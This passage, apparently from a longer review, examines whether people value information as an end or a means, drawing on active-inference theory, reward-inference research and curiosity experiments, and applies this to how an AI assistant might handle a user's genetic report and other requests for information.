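Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, a quantity with one part for reaching preferred outcomes and another, called epistemic value, for reducing uncertainty. Both parts come from a single formula, which supporters regard as an advantage because nobody has to decide separately how much curiosity to add.

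Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that the epistemic part acts as a belief-dependent reward. Their proof covers problems in which an agent makes as many observations as it likes, at a price, and then commits to a final action. The facts stay fixed throughout, and the agent doesn't discount. The value of making an observation is

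$$V(\text{observe})=-c+I(b)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a V(a,b')\big]$$

where $c$ is the price, $b'$ is the belief after the observation, and $I(b)$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty. The value of committing is simply the expected payoff. This is the same calculation that solves a ρ-POMDP whose reward is information gain, so the two agents choose identically.

Unlike Ben's reward, this one can change what an ideal planner does. The information gains add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty when the agent commits, so an agent that makes more observations earns a larger total. For the theorem to apply, the agent would also have to receive a reward equal to its remaining uncertainty when it commits, which would make the total the same however much it observes.

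Cooper and Velasquez measure uncertainty in nats, and a fair coin has 0.69 nats of uncertainty. In the coin example, someone who can still choose between the bet and the sure 6 would pay up to 2.69 for a look, while an expected-payoff maximiser would pay up to 2. Someone already committed to the bet would pay up to 0.69, and so would refuse to pay 1.

But suppose we write the same stakes in units ten times as large, so that the bet pays 1 and the look costs 0.1. The bonus is still 0.69, so the bettor now buys the look. Cooper and Velasquez present the weight on information as fixed at 1 by the theory, which is true once payoffs and uncertainty share a scale. A value learner would still have to find out how many nats a cent or a dollar is worth to a person, which is equivalent to estimating the weight.

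Their own tests suggest that a weight of 1 is reasonable but not ideal. Across five small problems, a weight of 1 produced the highest reward in two and a weight of 0.5 did in three. The agent explored too much in the problem where the penalty for a wrong final answer was no larger than the reward for a right one. The tests simulate how an agent should behave, so they don't show what weight people have.

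### Changing the situation

Observing a person in several situations may distinguish motives that look the same in one. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing a person in two environments identifies their rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The proof does not cover cases where the observer is wrong about the person's beliefs.

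Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply the same idea to a different pair of motives in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They assume that each member of a group cares partly about their own payoff and partly about everyone else's. An observer who sees only one group can't recover what its members want, even if it knows how altruistic each of them is. It can infer this much better by seeing the same individuals in different groups, because a guess about what someone wants may fit their behavior in one group but not in another.

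For information seeking, the useful changes affect only one motive. The table shows what each model predicts for a person who has only the motive it describes. In the last column, each moment of uncertainty lowers the person's utility.

| Change | Money only | Planning | Fixed bonus | Belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless information becomes free | Chosen half the time | Chosen half the time | Chosen more than half the time | Chosen more than half the time |
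| The price rises | Demand falls further below half | Demand falls, and drops below half once the price exceeds the use | Demand falls, and drops below half once the cost exceeds the bonus | Demand falls, and drops below half once the cost exceeds the relief |
| The person can now act on the information | No change | Demand rises | No change | No change |
| More plays remain | No change | Demand rises | No change | Demand rises if the uncertainty would last through them |
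| The result takes longer to appear | No change | No change if the information is useless | No change | Demand rises |
| The result will otherwise stay hidden | No change | No change if the information is useless | No change | Demand rises |
| The odds move away from even | No change | No change if the information is useless | No change | Demand falls |

People who explore more when more plays remain may be planning ahead, or they may dislike uncertainty and want to avoid wondering about the unknown machine on every play. An experiment can separate these motives better by varying whether people can act on the information while keeping the wait and the news the same.

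The delay is useful only if the early news arrives at a fixed time and the time of the final result varies, which was not the case in the Melbourne test with slow cards.

To see how the changes work together, suppose someone will pay at most the following amounts to see the coin:

| Situation | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Committed to the bet, result appears in a minute | 0.5 |
| Committed to the bet, result otherwise stays hidden | 1.5 |
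| Free to switch to the sure 6, result appears in a minute | 2.5 |

Being able to switch adds 2 to the price the person will pay, which is what the information is worth in money. Knowing the result instead of never learning it adds 1. The remaining 0.5 could be a bonus for looking or relief from a minute of uncertainty. If the experimenter doubles the wait and this last part rises to 1, the person is probably paying for relief, and if it stays at 0.5, they probably get a fixed bonus from looking.

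This assumes that the motives are additive, which may not be true. A person who can still switch may feel calmer about waiting, or more anxious because they have a decision to make. It also assumes that the person understands the rules in all three situations. If they mistakenly believed they could switch, the first two prices would be higher, so the experimenter should ask what they believe.

Experimenters have tried all of these changes, but mostly on different people in different games. In ordinary life nobody arranges them, so a value learner would have to look for cases where they happen by chance. For example, a traveller may check the price of a flight every day until they buy a ticket they can't return or exchange. If they stop checking soon after buying, they probably wanted the information to choose when to buy. If they are still checking a week later, the planning model doesn't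 easily explain it, though they may want the information for next year's trip.

### What researchers have inferred so far

Researchers have long known that a learner needs to allow for human limitations. In 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied how to infer preferences from people who are inconsistent about the future or hold false beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that people easily make such allowances for one another.

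Wu and Schrater (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, used a simulated forager's movements to infer what it wanted and believed, assuming it acted sensibly given its beliefs. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) aimed to infer how a decision-maker's beliefs change over a series of choices when the observer sees the choices but not the rewards.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that someone who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In one example, a person chooses between two actions, each of which produces an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and then repeats the action probably likes apples.

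Another small problem had four possible rewards, designed so that an experienced chooser would behave identically under all of them. When the simulated chooser was still learning and fairly consistent, the observer became almost certain of the true reward. In a grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer that wrongly treated a learning chooser as experienced gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. All the choosers were simulated, so we don't know how well this would work with people.

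Later work also finds that inference depends on having the right model of behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't, in general, infer both what a person wants and how they turn wants into choices from behaviour alone, even by preferring simpler explanations. In 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. They also found that a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model is sure to identify the best actions eventually only if the person takes those actions most often. A player exploring an unknown machine doesn't meet this condition if the learner leaves the later plays out of its calculation.

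Schwarzer and colleagues propose predicting reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the behaviour. They train a program on examples from tasks where the reward is known. The method worked well on simulated robot tasks, even when the examples were very poor attempts. However, the new behaviour has to be of the same kind as the examples. Applying the method to curiosity would also require examples from people whose desire to know is already known, and the experiments in the earlier sections were attempts to measure that desire.

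Some work on human data comes close. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 study by Hoiles and colleagues that used YouTube comments to infer both what people wanted and how much effort it took them to pay attention. The method treats taking in information as a burden, so it cannot represent someone who enjoys it. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 working paper by Lee, Sudhir and Wang on people who pay to read fiction in instalments. The paper separates the value of the present episode from the value of continuing by assuming that a reader who stops gets nothing further. The value of continuing presumably includes both the wish to find out what happens next and the pleasure of reading more, and separating those two would take a further assumption.

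Psychologists have fitted belief-dependent rewards to human choices for at least a decade. Examples include the uncertainty penalty in the Melbourne lottery and the anticipatory term that Kobayashi and Hsu added to their model. The researchers in those experiments knew the payoffs and the odds, so they had to estimate only the extra motive. Reward inference is harder because the payoffs are unknown too, and few studies seem to combine it with a reward for knowing.

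Recent theory mostly concerns how to design curious machines. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, for example, requires a curiosity reward to depend on the information an agent has and not on how the agent represents it, and shows that only rewards based on how often the agent visits each state meet this requirement. The requirement may be sensible for a machine, but people need not meet it. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that human demand for information depends on how far apart the prizes are in value.

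Rawat and Rust write that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise perfectly, or on telling whether a bad choice came from failing to work out the best option or from a false belief. When someone pays to learn a lottery result, it's also possible that they didn't choose badly.

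## Treating the wish to know as an end or as a means

Someone who pays to learn a lottery result early is making a mistake if they think the news will help them win. If they simply want to know, they are buying something they want at a price they accept, as people do when they buy a concert ticket. An assistant that advises people has to take some position on whether the person is making a mistake, because it should correct a misunderstanding but should not talk someone out of a pleasure.

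### Reasons to call it an end

The argument that knowing is an end for many people has four premises.

1. People give up money, effort and comfort for information that cannot change any choice open to them.
2. They keep doing so after researchers explain that it cannot.
3. If they wanted the information only to choose better, the explanation would stop them.
4. When they think it over, many people say they value knowing the truth whether or not they can use it.

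The experiments support the first two premises. The third is true, but it rules out only one kind of means. The explanation would not stop a patient from seeking a test result that he wants only so that he can sleep.

Defenders of the argument can reply with a point that the English bishop Joseph Butler made about pleasure in 1726. Eating pleases a hungry person because he already wants food, so the pleasure can't explain the hunger. In the same way, an answer may bring relief only because the person wanted the answer. This reply works for some people, but not for a patient who would be just as content with a sleeping pill, because he didn't want the result itself.

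The fourth premise has a long history in philosophy. Aristotle begins the *Metaphysics* by claiming that all people by nature desire to know, citing as evidence that we enjoy seeing things even when it is of no use to us. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, including that of making a great discovery, while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that we want to do things and be in contact with reality, not only to feel as though we are. If so, a convincing falsehood is no substitute for knowledge, even if it feels the same and nobody ever finds out.

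People might refuse Nozick's experience machine for other reasons, such as attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the question. He asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and many chose to stay. Nozick's example also involves only a small part of curiosity. Someone who would hate to live in an illusion may not care how many grains of sand are in their hand, Ernest Sosa's example of a truth that hardly anyone wants. Reflection seems to support an interest in certain truths, such as whether one's friends are sincere, more than an interest in truth as such.

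### Reasons to call it a means

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. People want information more when it is more useful.
2. They lose interest once they have it.
3. They often feel worse for having it.
4. If they wanted it as an end, they would want it whatever its use, go on caring about it once they had it, and be glad they got it.

On this view, the wish to know is a means to other ends, or a habit that people acquired through evolution or experience because information is so often useful.

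The first premise is well supported. For example, Americans waited longer for answers about the coronavirus when those answers were more useful. But the fourth premise sets too strict a test for what counts as an end. A man can love his garden for itself and love it more in the years when it feeds him. A stamp collector stops looking for a rare stamp once he owns it, but that doesn't show he never wanted it.

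Asking whether someone would mind forgetting a fact is a fairer test of whether they still care about knowing it. Most people would accept a penny to forget the answer to a trivia question, but few would agree to forget who their father was, even though they stopped wondering about it long ago.

The third premise needs evidence about how people feel after they look. Several experiments have collected it.

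### Choosing to know and being glad to know

The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes Hsee and Ruan's experiments with joke pens. In one, 54 students could click pens to pass the time while they waited for what they thought was the real study. Some saw five pens with red stickers, which gave a shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. They clicked about three of the ten. Others saw ten pens with yellow stickers, knew only that some had batteries, and clicked about five.

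The students who could tell the pens apart clicked about two red ones, which gave shocks, and one green one, which didn't, so some bored students found a shock more interesting than no shock. If half the yellow pens were live, five clicks on them gave about two and a half shocks, hardly more than the two that the first group chose knowingly. So the experiment is better evidence that uncertainty attracts people than that it leads them into harm.

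In another experiment, participants saw 48 buttons on a screen that each played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. People clicked about 39 buttons when most didn't show which sound they would play, compared with about 28 when most did, and they were happier afterwards in the second case. In an online version with hidden pictures of insects, people who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice uncovered fewer pictures and ended up happier.

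In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, independent of the consequences. The experiment with insects is some evidence against that independence, because thinking about the consequences first reduced the desire.

In *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021) had participants choose how many times to pump up a balloon, up to 12. Participants earned points for each pump unless the balloon burst, and the computer set each balloon's limit at random. After a win, they could find out how many more pumps the balloon would have taken, which nearly always meant the disappointing news that they could have won more.

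Each of the five experiments had 30 participants. When looking was free, people looked after 67% of their wins. They looked after 56% and 46% in the two experiments where looking took four seconds of fast key presses, and after 44% where they had to wait five seconds. When they had to give up 5 points to look, roughly 2% of a typical win, they looked after only 18%. Different people took part in each experiment, and some were students working for course credit, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

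People felt worse after looking than after declining, and the more they had missed, the worse they felt. They also tended to take more risk in the next round, which on average slightly reduced their chance of winning. They might have learned something from the information, because they averaged five pumps when six or seven would have earned the most. But in simulations by FitzGibbon and colleagues, players who adjusted to the limits they saw did hardly any better than players who only noticed whether each balloon had burst.

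The researchers then gave 361 people ten practice rounds and only one round for money, so that no one could hope to use the information. The 216 who won could see what they had missed if they accepted a 30-second wait for the code they needed to collect their payment, and 71% did. On a scale from −200 to 200, their mood fell by an average of 113 points, compared with 21 for those who declined. People chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the limits were random, and those who looked felt worse the more they had missed, which suggests that the news itself lowered their mood.

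In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) had 38 people play the same game in a brain scanner. They looked after 52% of their wins and again felt worse for it. The caudate, a part of the striatum, was more active when people chose to look. When they saw the limit, activity in the caudate and the neighbouring nucleus accumbens rose with the amount they had missed. Activity in regions that respond to reward therefore rose with news that lowered people's mood, which is another reason not to treat such activity as a sign that something is good for a person.

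Missed winnings always look bad, but in ordinary life the option a person passed up may have been worse than the one they chose. In *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, Bogani, Tentori and colleagues (2024) had 620 people draw a card from one of two decks, then offered to show them the card they would have drawn from the other. The researchers compared adults aged 18 to 40 with those aged 65 and over, because older people seem to feel regret less strongly and so might be less keen to look.

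When looking was free, people looked about half the time, and more often after losing than after winning. When it cost 5 pence of the 65 they received at the start of each round, younger adults looked 7% of the time and older adults 9%. Older adults were more curious than younger adults only when looking was free and the decks differed, which made the choice of deck deliberate. They then looked 54% of the time, compared with 46% for younger adults, partly because 29% of the older adults looked in every round.

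Bogani and colleagues think that people look partly to manage regret, since the other card may turn out to be worse. But people who had drawn the worst card in the game, a loss of 60 pence, still looked 49% of the time, even though they knew every card in the other deck was better. The researchers suggest these people hoped the other card would be only slightly better. FitzGibbon and Murayama's *Counterfactual curiosity* (2022) describes a card game in which 75% of four- and five-year-olds peeked at the unchosen card at least some of the time. Being able to replay the round did not change how often they peeked.

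### Why people look at what will hurt

In their 2020 review, FitzGibbon and colleagues explain such choices using the distinction between wanting and liking, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others developed partly to explain drug addiction. Wanting is an urge that comes before a reward, and liking is the pleasure of receiving it. A person can feel a strong urge for information they don't expect to enjoy.

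This account predicts that the urge is strongest when the information is available at once. The review describes experiments by Kruger and Evans in which people were more willing to seek unpleasant information, for example by eavesdropping on a conversation about themselves, if they would get it immediately. They were also more willing to seek it for themselves than for somebody else. Someone who calmly weighed the value of the information would probably show both patterns less clearly.

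This is the best support for the third premise of the argument for treating the wish to know as a means, but it has a gap. Participants regretted having stopped pumping too soon, and the ratings don't measure whether they also regretted having looked. A person who learns that a friend is ill feels worse for knowing, but usually would not choose to be ignorant. Finding out whether people wished they hadn't looked would have required asking them, or offering them a way to commit in advance to not looking.

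*Metacognition of curiosity* (Kim, Sakaki and Murayama, 2023) compares what people plan with what they do. In five experiments, 243 people played a game in which a face-down card turned over after five seconds, and a heart won them points. They could turn the card over early, sometimes for a fee. Before each set of eight cards, participants in four of the experiments predicted how often they would do so, and those in the fifth predicted how often someone similar would. On average, participants turned cards over early about 7 percentage points more often than they had predicted. Practice did not seem to eliminate this gap, although most participants played 18 sets.

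In a further experiment with 336 people, making a prediction led people to turn over fewer cards, just as thinking first about how they would feel had led people to uncover fewer insects.

Kim and colleagues think that people fail to appreciate how rewarding information will be, because it is intangible until they have it. They cite similar findings about dull tasks, which people enjoy more than they expect to. If this is right, people who look more than they planned simply predicted wrongly, and have discovered something they value. But the data would look the same if people predicted what they thought was sensible and then gave in to an urge. The insect example fits this second explanation better, although a good detective story fits the first. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether people were glad they had looked, so their experiments can't show which explanation is right.

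The points in the card game were also worth little. Participants didn't know how much money the points stood for, and everyone received the same small bonus.

### Several motives at once

A third position accepts that both arguments are partly right. It starts from the premises that usefulness, anticipation and curiosity each lead to a prediction that the others don't, and that experiments have confirmed each prediction in some setting. Its last premise is that people differ in which of these motives they follow, as Kobayashi and colleagues found when people chose which of two prizes to see.

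Changing one feature of the situation at a time can show how much each component of a mixture contributes, which answers the objection that a mixture with enough components can fit anything. In the coin example, the chance to switch raised the highest price a person would pay from 0.5 to 2.5, so four fifths of that price comes from the use of the information and a fifth from something else. For a trivia answer, these shares might be reversed. For a medical test result, the share that doesn't come from use might be negative, because the person dreads the news that would help them.

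This seems the most plausible of the three positions, because anyone who holds either of the others has to explain away good experiments. But it leaves open how to classify the part of the wish to know that usefulness doesn't explain, which may include love of knowledge, habit and a wish to calm one's nerves.

### Three tests and five cases

Three questions help to classify a wish to know as an end or a means. Does the person still want to know after learning that the answer is useless? Would they be satisfied with a substitute that brought the calm or the better decision without the knowledge? Do they endorse the wish when they think about it?

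A wish to know is instrumental if it disappears when the answer stops being useful. If the wish remains, asking whether a substitute would satisfy the person can help show whether they want the answer or relief. Whether they endorse the wish is a separate question, because people can want things they wish they didn't. Their endorsement matters when deciding whether others should help satisfy the wish.

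The table gives the likely answers for a typical person in five cases.

| Case | Does the wish survive uselessness? | Would a substitute do? | Endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of a recorded match | Yes | No, and the bare score would spoil it | Yes |
| A genetic test with no treatment | For some people | For some, relief from worry | Varies a great deal |
| A trivia answer | Yes, for a while | Often, a change of subject | Mildly |
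| A rival's salary | Often | Yes, if the aim is to negotiate | Often not |
| A scientist's last open question | Yes | Not a false answer | Yes |

A fan who has recorded a match wants to know who won, but he will cover his ears to avoid hearing the result because he wants to find out by watching. Learning the result is part of the evening he is looking forward to, and he values it only if it comes at the end.

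With the genetic test, it may help to ask people to imagine a drug that would remove their worry without telling them their result. Some would take the drug and skip the test, and others would still want to know. Their answers may not match what they later do, just as some volunteers who told the Alzheimer's researchers they were interested later turned the offer down.

Kim and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment from 1998 in which George Loewenstein and others let people choose between the answers to trivia questions and a chocolate bar. People chose the answers more often than a separate group predicted that they themselves would. The chocolate did nothing for the wish to know, so it was something people gave up for the answers rather than a substitute for them, though the two are easy to confuse. A better test of whether someone wants the answer for its own sake would be to change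 the subject for ten minutes and see whether they ask again. Someone who doesn't was probably bothered by a gap in their knowledge that would have stopped bothering them anyway.

A rival's salary is useful to a person who is about to ask for a raise, but the usual pay for the job would be nearly as useful. If they still want the rival's figure once they know the usual pay, or after the negotiation is over, they probably want to compare themselves with the rival. This is a lot like wanting to see the card one didn't draw, and many people would say afterwards that they were better off not knowing.

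A dying biologist may want to learn whether her last hypothesis was true, even though she will publish nothing more and has no use for the answer. If she is like the people Nozick had in mind, a comforting lie would not satisfy her. But if a colleague handed her the solution, she might feel robbed, which would mean she wanted to work out the answer more than she wanted to have it. Not everyone would endorse a scientist's curiosity without limit. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asks whether people pursue research such as developing new weapons partly to satisfy their curiosity, without enough attention to the risks.

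None of the three tests is foolproof. A habit can persist after an explanation, just as a love of knowledge can. People may also endorse their curiosity because it sounds better than admitting to envy or nerves.

### One request and two simple assistants

Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant her genetic report and asks what she should do. The report shows that codeine will do little for her pain, because her body barely converts it into its active form. It also shows a raised risk of a dementia that nobody can yet prevent.

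An assistant built on the means-only model would tell her to ask her doctor for a different painkiller. This is the best advice available, and by that model it is complete. The assistant wouldn't explain why codeine won't work, because the explanation changes no choice she faces today, and it wouldn't mention the dementia, because she can do nothing about it. If she had asked whether to stay up to watch a match she had recorded, the same assistant might check the score and tell her to go to bed because her team lost 3–0.

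A defender of the means-only model could fairly say that the assistant left out the codeine explanation only because it was short-sighted, since the explanation might help her with other drugs or let her notice a mistake in the advice. But looking further ahead doesn't help with the match or the dementia, where what matters is how she would feel about knowing, and the model doesn't count that.

An assistant that treats a user's wish to know as an end would assume she values knowing for its own sake, and would need evidence of what she likes to know. Clicks are the easiest evidence to collect. If she has opened several articles about dementia late at night, the assistant would infer that she values news about dementia. It would start with the finding she may least want to hear, then show her more articles.

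A value learner would be wrong to treat every act of looking as a wish that the person endorses. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan study this problem for media platforms. In their model, the platform's owners want to make users better off but can see only how much people use it. Users have inconsistent preferences, and in the moment they often choose what they don't want overall. They may spend long sessions on a platform that gives them very little, and changes to the platform can keep raising their use until they suddenly quit.

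Suppose a news feed can appeal to readers' curiosity with either teasers or explainers. Readers open 40 of every 100 teasers and lose 1 unit of value from each one they open. They open 20 of every 100 explainers and gain 3 units from each. A system that counts clicks will prefer teasers, though 100 teasers leave readers 40 units worse off in total and 100 explainers leave them 60 units better off.

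Simply aiming for fewer clicks isn't the answer either. If clearer headlines raised the number of explainers that people open from 20 to 30, readers would gain another 30 units of value. If vaguer headlines raised the number of teasers they open from 40 to 50, readers would lose another 10. Clicks rise by 10 in both cases. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan conclude more generally that whether more engagement makes people better off depends on what kind of change produced it.

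Lau and colleagues mention people who have just bought a house and keep checking property websites to see whether they should have waited for something cheaper. A recommender that learned from those visits would send them new listings every morning. If their visits dropped after the purchase, that would show they had wanted the listings to help them choose, but continued visits would not show that they were glad to see them.

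### An assistant that asks

A mixed model gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose a share $p$ of people in the woman's position would gain $g$ from hearing about the dementia, the rest would lose $l$, and asking costs everyone a small amount of trouble $c$. If people know their own minds, the average results are

$$\text{tell: } pg-(1-p)\,l\qquad \text{ask: } pg-c\qquad \text{say nothing: } 0$$

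Suppose a fraction $p$ of people want to know something. Telling one of them brings a gain of $g$, telling anyone else brings a loss of $l$, and asking first imposes a burden of $c$. Asking is better than telling everyone when $(1-p)\,l$ is larger than $c$, and better than saying nothing when $pg$ is larger than $c$. In Sunstein's survey, 47% of people wanted to know about Alzheimer's disease. If $g$ is 4, $l$ is 10 and $c$ is 1, telling everyone averages −3.4 and asking averages 0.9. For a trivia answer that 95% of people would like, with a gain and loss of 1 and a burden of 0.2, telling averages 0.9 and asking averages 0.75. An assistant that asked permission before every fact would be a nuisance, so it should ask only before giving news that could hurt and that nobody can take back.

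The woman's case also shows that an assistant can reveal a finding by asking whether she wants to hear it. If it reads her report, finds the dementia risk and then asks whether she would like to hear about conditions with no treatment, she will guess that it found one. It has to ask everyone that question before it opens their report. Then it can tell her about the codeine, offer to explain why, and discuss the other findings only if she has said yes.

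Another difficulty is that asking may create the urge to know. A person who was not thinking about dementia now knows they can get an answer with one word, and Kruger and Evans's results suggest that this is when people are most likely to seek news that will hurt them. It would be better to ask well before the answer is available and to have people imagine how they would feel in each case, since imagining this reduced looking and raised happiness in the experiment with insects.

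People's answers will still be imperfect. If Kim and colleagues are right that people underrate information before they have it, some of those who say no would have been glad to know. But refusing by mistake is less serious than accepting by mistake, because people can change their minds after refusing but cannot forget what they have heard. So the assistant can accept a refusal and mention once that the offer stands.

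Sometimes a person wants the answer, but not yet. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, includes this in a formula for the value of pursuing a question:

$$V=\psi I-\lambda C+\tau L-\phi O$$

$I$ is the value of the answer itself, $C$ is the cost of getting it, and $L$ is the later value of the further questions the answer raises. $O$ is the value of leaving the question open for now, for example because a scientist wants to be free to run a more informative experiment or a patient doesn't want the result. The Greek letters are weights for how much a particular person cares about each.

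Suppose all the weights are 1 and a researcher has a question with $I=3$, $L=1$ and $O=5$. Finding the answer by herself has a cost of 4, so she leaves the question open. An assistant that can answer instantly reduces that cost to zero. If it ignores $O$, it will value answering at 4 and tell her immediately, but if it counts $O$, the value is −1, so it should help her plan the experiment without revealing the answer. Ignoring $O$ did little harm when answers were hard to get, because the cost kept many questions open anyway.

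An assistant that refuses to answer a plain question because it has decided the person would benefit from wondering is being paternalistic. It overrides the person just as much as an assistant that spoils the match. The researcher knows better than the assistant whether $O$ is large, so the assistant should ask whether she wants the answer, a hint or a way to test it, and give her the answer if she chooses that.

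Monosov also suggests that the weights may change over time. Someone who gets used to quick, easy answers may come to care more about settling a question at once and less about where it leads. The opposite could happen if easy answers leave people with more time for hard questions or open up new ones. Monosov offers this as a framework for later research and has no data on which effect is larger. If the weights do change, a preference someone stated a year ago may no longer hold, and an assistant that relies on it would have to ask again.
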